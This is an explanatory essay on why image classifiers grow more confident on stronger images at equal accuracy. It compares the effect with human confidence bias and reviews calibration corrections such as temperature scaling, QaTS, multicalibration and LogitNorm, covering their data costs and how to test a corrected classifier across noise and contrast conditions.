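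To test whether networks adapt to their own training images, 200 two-class networks were trained in each of the four regimes, which combined contrast and noise differently, and every network was tested on images from all four. Meta-d′, a measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, was generally highest for the networks trained on the regime being tested.

This is good evidence that training shapes confidence to suit the images, but weaker evidence that the result is optimal. A network can do better than networks trained under three other regimes and still fall short of what its images allow. Meta-d′ doesn't depend on average confidence, so it cannot show that the gap is an advantage. Networks may also simply label familiar images more accurately, which tends to raise meta-d′.

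The standard digit networks' confidence scores are "rational" in the sense that they make good use of limited information, but not in the stronger sense that the images themselves require a gap. For the networks trained with only contrast or only noise varying, the gap could come from a strategy that was correct throughout training, which is closer to what Webb and colleagues mean.

It is less clear how far this depends on *natural* images. In RIKEN's *Artificial intelligence shares our confidence bias* (2023), Hakwan Lau, one of the researchers, says that the model "learns from the noise structure of natural images". But the experimenters chose the contrast ranges and added the noise with a random number generator. The four regimes show that such ranges matter, but they do not show which ranges people or cameras encounter.

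Some experiments suggest that people's confidence reflects their past experience. West, A-Izzeddin and colleagues (2025), in *Priors for natural image statistics inform confidence in perceptual decisions*, asked people to judge which way up small patches of natural scenes belonged. Their judgements and confidence matched a model that had learned how visual features are usually distributed in such scenes. Van Marcke, Le Denmat and colleagues, in *Manipulating Prior Beliefs Causally Induces Under- and Overconfidence*, changed what people believed about their own performance during training, which altered their later confidence. Neither experiment varied the range of contrast and noise that people had practised on, which would be the closest human equivalent of the four regimes.

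### Reversing the bias by changing the question

Kozyra and colleagues object that training statistics alone cannot explain how quickly people's bias can change. They rely on an experiment in *Visual attention modulates the integration of goal-relevant evidence and not value* (Sepulveda, Usher and colleagues, 2020), in which 32 people saw pairs of circles filled with dots. In some blocks people chose the circle with more dots, and in others the circle with fewer. A larger total number of dots made them slightly more confident when they were looking for more (z = 2.06) and much less confident when they were looking for fewer (z = −7.14). Another group chose between two snacks. A higher total value made them more confident when they picked one to eat and less confident when they picked one to avoid.

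These people switched between blocks without being retrained, which the digit networks of Webb and colleagues could not do. If a two-class network were used to name the *fainter* of two superimposed digits, the answer would be the digit it did not output, with the same confidence score, which would still rise when both digits became stronger. The many-answer model of Kozyra and colleagues can switch immediately. They offer it as a complementary mechanism, and it doesn't contradict the effect of the four regimes.

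Sepulveda and colleagues instead attribute the reversal to where people look. People looked longer at the circle that suited the question, and a model that gave that circle extra weight reproduced the reversal. Without the extra weight, the total number of dots no longer affected confidence in the simulations. A classifier that processes a whole still image in one pass has no equivalent of these eye movements, so the reversal in people may do little to explain why classifiers have a gap.

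The objection also depends on the network having been trained on only one question. People have a lifetime of practice at finding both the larger and the smaller of two things. A network trained on both questions, with the question as an extra input, might switch between them as quickly as people do, without any change to its weights.

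## Correcting the gap and checking the correction

The usual remedy for an overconfident classifier is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by one constant, the temperature T, before the sigmoid or softmax. An engineer picks the T that gives the lowest classification loss on held-out images. A temperature above 1 makes every score less extreme. With T = 3, a two-class logit of 3 gives a score of 0.73 instead of 0.95. The predicted label stays the same, because dividing by a positive number doesn't change which logit is largest.

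Shekhar and Rahnev applied temperature scaling to their grating networks in *Human-like dissociations between confidence and accuracy in convolutional neural networks*. It lowered mean confidence from 0.968 to 0.737 in the four-layer network, from 0.964 to 0.783 in VGG-19 and from 0.982 to 0.748 in ResNet-50. Accuracy was about 0.70, so the scaling removed most of the overconfidence. But all three designs still had higher confidence on the high-strength images.

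### Why one temperature is not enough

In the two-class example with doubled evidence, the correct score is sigmoid(|x|) in the low-strength condition and sigmoid(|x|/2) in the high-strength condition, so the correct temperatures are 1 and 2, respectively. Fitting a single temperature to an even mix of the two conditions gives about 1.6, which is wrong for both.

The table shows how each correction changes mean confidence and the answers a user accepts at a fixed threshold of 0.82. Accuracy is 69.1% throughout.

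| Correction | Mean confidence, low and high strength | Accepted per 1,000, low and high | Wrong answers accepted, low and high |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69% and 80% | 181 and 507 | 23 and 106 |
| One temperature of 1.6 | 63% and 72% | 31 and 287 | 2 and 45 |
| Temperature of 2 for high strength only | 69% and 69% | 181 and 181 | 23 and 23 |

The single temperature reduces the number of accepted mistakes, but mostly by making the network reject more answers. It narrows the confidence gap only from 10.5 points to about 9. No other single temperature would close the gap, because dividing by the same number leaves the high-strength evidence twice as large. A very high temperature would shrink the gap only by pushing every score towards 0.5.

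Halving the evidence in only the high-strength condition restores calibration in both conditions, at every score and not just on average. It doesn't change any labels or the order of the scores within each condition, so type-2 AUROC stays at 0.66.

A confidence head's logit needs to be shifted as well as scaled. Suppose a head gives every faint digit a score of 0.45 when 55% of the predicted labels are right. Its logit is negative, so no positive temperature can raise the score above 0.5. Platt scaling can, because it replaces the logit z with a + bz, where a and b are constants fitted separately for each condition. Since the head doesn't choose the label, shifting its output cannot affect accuracy.

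### Estimating the condition from the image

A deployed system, unlike an experimenter, usually has to work out which condition an image belongs to. It can often estimate the noise level from a single image, as Kadkhodaie and colleagues showed for photographs, and could use that estimate to set the temperature.

Noise alone isn't enough, though. With class means at −μ and +μ and a standard deviation of σ, the right temperature is

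T = σ² / (2μ)

If μ grows in proportion to contrast and σ in proportion to noise, doubling both contrast and noise doubles the right temperature. Doubling only the noise quadruples it, and doubling only the contrast halves it. A correction tuned on the matched pair with noise as its only input would therefore be too weak for images whose noise rises while their contrast stays the same.

A simple version that uses both is

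log T = a + b log(noise) + d log(contrast)

In the example, b would be 2 and d would be −1. Evidence in a real network won't follow this rule exactly, so it makes sense to fit the three constants by minimising the classification loss on held-out images that cover the whole range of contrast and noise. (For a confidence head, the slope and the shift would both depend on the two estimates.)

In the example, a 3.5% error in the estimated noise level changes the temperature by about 7% and confidence by about 1 percentage point. An estimator that always underestimates the noise by 10% would leave the network about 3 points overconfident. Contrast is harder to estimate than noise, so it is probably the larger source of error.

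### Newer corrections that use only the logits

Much recent research replaces the single temperature with one that varies from image to image. Zhan and Shen (2026) give a good reason for this in *Order-Preserving Calibration with Input-Dependent Monotone Logit Maps*. They took CIFAR-100 images whose top logit was between 10 and 11 and split them in half by the gap between the top two logits. The network was overconfident by 18.1 points on the half with the smaller gaps and by 4.3 points on the other half.

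Their method replaces each logit u with

α(u + h(u; v))

where α is a fixed scale, h is a small neural network and v holds the image's two largest softmax probabilities. After every training step, the program shrinks the weights of h if necessary, so that h can never fall as fast as u rises. The new logits therefore keep the order of the old ones, and no label changes. On CIFAR-100 this lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) to 1.89%, compared with 3.43% for the best of twelve other methods. On ImageNet it only equalled the best of them.

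Chakraborty, Fillioux and colleagues (2026), in *Quantile-Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration*, use a simpler rule called QaTS:

T = a(1 − q) + b

where q is the share of calibration images with a confidence no higher than this one's. The least confident answers get a temperature near a + b and the most confident get b.

Neither method can correct the confidence scores in the doubled-evidence example. Two answers with the same |x|, one from each condition, have identical logits and the same confidence rank, so they get the same correction even though they need different ones. With ten classes, the other eight logits might carry some information about noise, but nobody seems to have tested this.

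Zhan and Shen's method would be easy to extend by adding estimates of noise and contrast to v, because their proof that labels stay the same requires only that all classes of one image share the same map. The limit on h would have to be loose enough to allow the range of stretches needed. If L is the steepest slope allowed for h, the largest and smallest stretches of the logits differ by a factor of (1 + L)/(1 − L), so a factor of 2 requires an L of at least one third.

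Group Calibration, one of the methods that Chakraborty and colleagues compared with theirs, already adjusts the temperature using the network's internal features. They fitted every method on clean CIFAR-100 images and then applied it unchanged to corrupted ones, with noise, blur, weather effects and digital artefacts. The classifier was a vision transformer, and the figures are ECE in percentage points. (Isotonic regression fits a rising step function from old scores to new ones.)

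| Correction | Clean images | Mildest corruption | Most severe corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8 | 15.7 | 33.0 |
| One temperature | 9.4 | 13.9 | 29.3 |
| Isotonic regression | 4.7 | 13.8 | 20.6 |
| Group Calibration | 5.4 | 10.1 | 22.6 |
| QaTS | 2.3 | 3.4 | 9.9 |

Using internal features helped, but less than QaTS did. We can't tell from this test which would reduce a confidence gap more, because the test didn't hold accuracy equal as the corruption got worse. Temperature scaling seems to be the only correction anyone has tested at equal accuracy, and it didn't remove the gap.

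### Multicalibration as a repair

Multicalibration, which requires calibration on several sets of images at once, comes with its own repair procedure. The version by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues works on a finished predictor. Applied to confidence scores, it goes roughly like this:

1. Sort the held-out answers into cells by group and by score, such as "high strength, score between 0.7 and 0.8".
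2. Find a cell where mean confidence and accuracy differ by more than a chosen tolerance.
3. Shift every score in that cell by the difference.
4. Repeat until no cell fails.

In the doubled-evidence example, the procedure would raise a pooled score of 0.75 by about 0.07 in the low-strength condition and lower it by the same amount in the high-strength one. If the groups overlap, correcting one cell can disturb another, so several rounds may be needed.

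The repairs must eventually end, because each one lowers the squared loss by the cell's share of the images times the square of the shift. Błasiok and colleagues point out that the repairs also make the predictor more complex. To use them on new images, a program must store them as a list and apply them in the same order, as *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) describes. It also needs each new image's group, which again requires estimating noise and contrast.

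Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) ran the broadest test of such repairs in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* They defined 10 to 20 groups in each dataset and measured the calibration error of the worst one. On Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images for cancer detection, the repair cut a vision transformer's worst-group calibration error from 0.07 to 0.02. It helped in five of six experiments on images and text. It did not significantly improve the calibration of simple neural networks on tables of personal and financial data, where calibration error was already fairly low in every group.

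Isotonic regression, which applies the same correction to every group, improved the worst group in four of the six image and text experiments, probably because the groups were miscalibrated in much the same way. When two conditions need opposite corrections at the same score, as in the doubled-evidence example, a rule based only on the score can't make both.

Hansen and colleagues studied only two-class problems and warn that more classes can require far more data. A confidence score for a ten-digit classifier avoids much of this difficulty because each prediction is either right or wrong.

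A newer approach avoids sorting scores into cells at every round. In *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration*, Globus-Harris and Livni Navon (2026) analyse a procedure that repeatedly trains a small model on the input features and the current score, then uses its output as the next score. The procedure stops when a round lowers the squared loss by less than a set amount. With noise and contrast as features, a decision tree could learn to lower high scores only on noisy, high-contrast images. They prove that the scores are multicalibrated after a final rounding step if the small models are flexible enough. The work is theoretical and includes no experiments on image classifiers.

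### Limiting the logits during training

If larger pixel values produce larger logits, one could also train the network in a way that ignores the logits' size. LogitNorm does this by dividing the list of logits f by its length ‖f‖ and a constant τ before computing the training loss:

loss = −log softmax(f / (τ‖f‖)) for the true class

Dividing logits of 2, 1 and 0 by their vector length gives 0.89, 0.45 and 0, and logits of 4, 2 and 0 give the same result. If the network also does this division when it classifies new images, scaling up all the logits together no longer raises confidence. This would remove a gap that came purely from scaling. The logits of the digit and grating networks scale only roughly, so some of their gap would probably remain.

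The size of the logits can also carry useful information. For example, if a two-class network's logits are always equal and opposite, dividing them by their norm always gives 0.71 and −0.71, so every answer gets the same confidence. This removes the gap, but the confidence scores can no longer help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

In *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that LogitNorm confines the network's internal features to a few directions and lowers accuracy somewhat. Their alternative divides the logits by the image's average distance from the boundaries between the chosen class and the other classes. They report that it keeps accuracy high and improves calibration. But with two classes, this division also makes every confidence score equal, so it is unsuitable for a task like the gratings.

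Methods that only shrink logits can reduce overconfidence without narrowing the gap between image conditions. If logits are twice as large in one condition as in another, they can still be twice as large after both shrink. In *Beyond scalar losses* (2026), a changed training procedure shrank the logits of networks that outline structures in medical images and reduced their overconfidence, but this reduction is not evidence of a smaller gap.

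### What the corrections cost

Every condition-specific correction needs labelled images from each condition. In the doubled-evidence example, estimating a condition's temperature from 1,000 held-out images gives a standard error of about 8%, which moves mean confidence by about 1 point. With 100 images, the standard error is about 25%, which moves mean confidence by 3 to 4 points. Correcting 15 score bins separately requires many more images, because 1,000 images leave 67 per bin and a standard error of nearly 6 points in each, almost as large as the 7-point errors the correction is meant to fix. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives the same warning about fitting separate temperatures to classes or bins.

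Multicalibration needs even more data. According to Globus-Harris and Livni Navon, the number of examples required grows with at least the cube of the precision, and with about the fourth power for standard repair procedures, so halving the tolerated error can take 8 to 16 times as many images. Hansen and colleagues used only groups larger than 0.5% of the data because smaller ones encourage overfitting. Reusing the classifier's training images is also risky, since on one credit dataset, reusing training data made the worst-group error of many repaired models 0.05 to 0.1 higher than with fresh data.

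A correction can also fail on kinds of noise it wasn't fitted on. QaTS did best on the corrupted images, but its ECE still rose from 2.3 to 9.9 points. When Chakraborty and colleagues made the correction more flexible, by letting the temperature follow a line with ten segments instead of one, the error hardly changed on clean images but rose to 10.6 points on the most severely corrupted ones.

Corrections that rely on a noise estimate may fail on blurred images. Blur makes an image harder to label but also smooths away the variation between neighbouring pixels. An estimator trained on independent pixel noise could therefore give a blurred image an unusually low noise estimate, and the correction would raise confidence when it should lower it.

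Some corrections change the predicted labels as well as the scores. Zhan and Shen found that histogram binning, which replaces the scores in each bin with a measured frequency, raised the error rate on CIFAR-100 from 20.78% to 22.22%. Even methods designed to keep the order of the classes can change it. InvLT, for example, penalises maps that reverse the order but does not rule them out. On ImageNet, four of its ten fitted maps decreased over a range containing 32% to 55% of the test logits. Neither accuracy nor calibration error revealed the problem, so flexible maps need a direct check that they preserve order.

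The evidence is mixed on whether feature clipping, which caps large values inside the network, affects accuracy. *Feature Clipping for Uncertainty Calibration* (2024) reported no significant effect. Chakraborty and colleagues found that clipping had lower accuracy than their label-preserving method in 94% of 161 comparisons, sometimes by 4 to 6 points when some classes were rare.

Changing the training loss carries a similar risk. *h-calibration* notes that such methods require retraining and tend to lower accuracy. They can also harm metacognitive sensitivity. Label smoothing, for example, trains a network to give the right class a probability slightly below 1. *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* (Xia, Laurent and colleagues, 2024) found that it consistently made wrong answers harder to reject, because it shrinks the top logit more when the predicted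 label is likely to be right.

For a classifier already in use, the best first choice is therefore a temperature (or, for a confidence head, a slope and a shift) that depends smoothly on estimated noise and contrast. This correction has few constants to fit and cannot change the predicted labels. If retraining is possible, using a wider range of training images addresses the problem earlier.

### Checking the corrected scores

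The check needs three separate sets of images: one to fit the correction, one to find equally hard settings and one for the final test. MNIST's 10,000 test digits are too few to divide three ways, so the first two sets should come from digits held out of training.

The final test should include conditions that played no part in fitting the correction. Suppose an engineer fitted it to digits with noise levels of 1 and 2. These tests would then be useful:

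| New test images | Fault they can reveal |
|---|---|
| Noise of 1.5 | The correction works only at the levels used for fitting |
| Noise of 2.5 | It fails just outside the fitted range |
| Two superimposed digits, same noise throughout | It responds to noise but not to overall strength |
| Blur, or noise that varies smoothly across the image | The noise estimate is misleading |
| Clean digits | It harms confidence on ordinary images |

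The superimposed digits are an especially good test because a correction based only on noise would be the same for both conditions and leave much of the gap in place.

*A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) offers software that puts different kinds of image damage on a common severity scale, for instance by how closely the altered image resembles the original. This scale is a convenient starting point, but equally altered images can differ in how hard they are to label. Each new pair of conditions therefore needs its own search for equal accuracy, followed by an equivalence test on fresh images. If the correction changed any predicted labels, the old pairs also need matching again.

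The engineer should then measure mean confidence, the calibration curve and type-2 AUROC in each condition, before and after the correction. The engineer should decide in advance how small the gap has to be, say 2 points, and require the gap's whole confidence interval to fall within that margin. Measuring AUROC helps catch a correction that closes the gap by making all the scores alike. *Bigger or Cheaper?* (2026) tested vision-language models and found that one model's stated confidence had an ECE of only 0.011 but an AUROC of 0.56, barely better than guessing. The same model's internal confidence had a higher ECE, 0.053, but an AUROC of 0.95.

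Finally, the engineer should pick one acceptance threshold, keep it fixed and count the mistakes among the accepted answers in every condition. *Bigger or Cheaper?* did this with a threshold that accepted 90% of a small model's answers on clean images, of which 2% were wrong. In low light, the threshold accepted 48% of the answers, but 12% of those were wrong. Under glare, it accepted 65%, and 18% of those were wrong. A larger model had no errors among the answers accepted at its own threshold. The damaged images were harder as well as different, so these figures mix the effects of difficulty and image condition, which a test at equal accuracy would separate.

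Scores that pass the check once may not stay calibrated. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) notes that convolutional networks tend to lose calibration on data unlike their training images, and treats calibration as something to monitor over time. For a deployed classifier, this means regularly labelling a sample of new images by hand, including some the system accepted, and sorting them by estimated noise and contrast before comparing confidence with accuracy.
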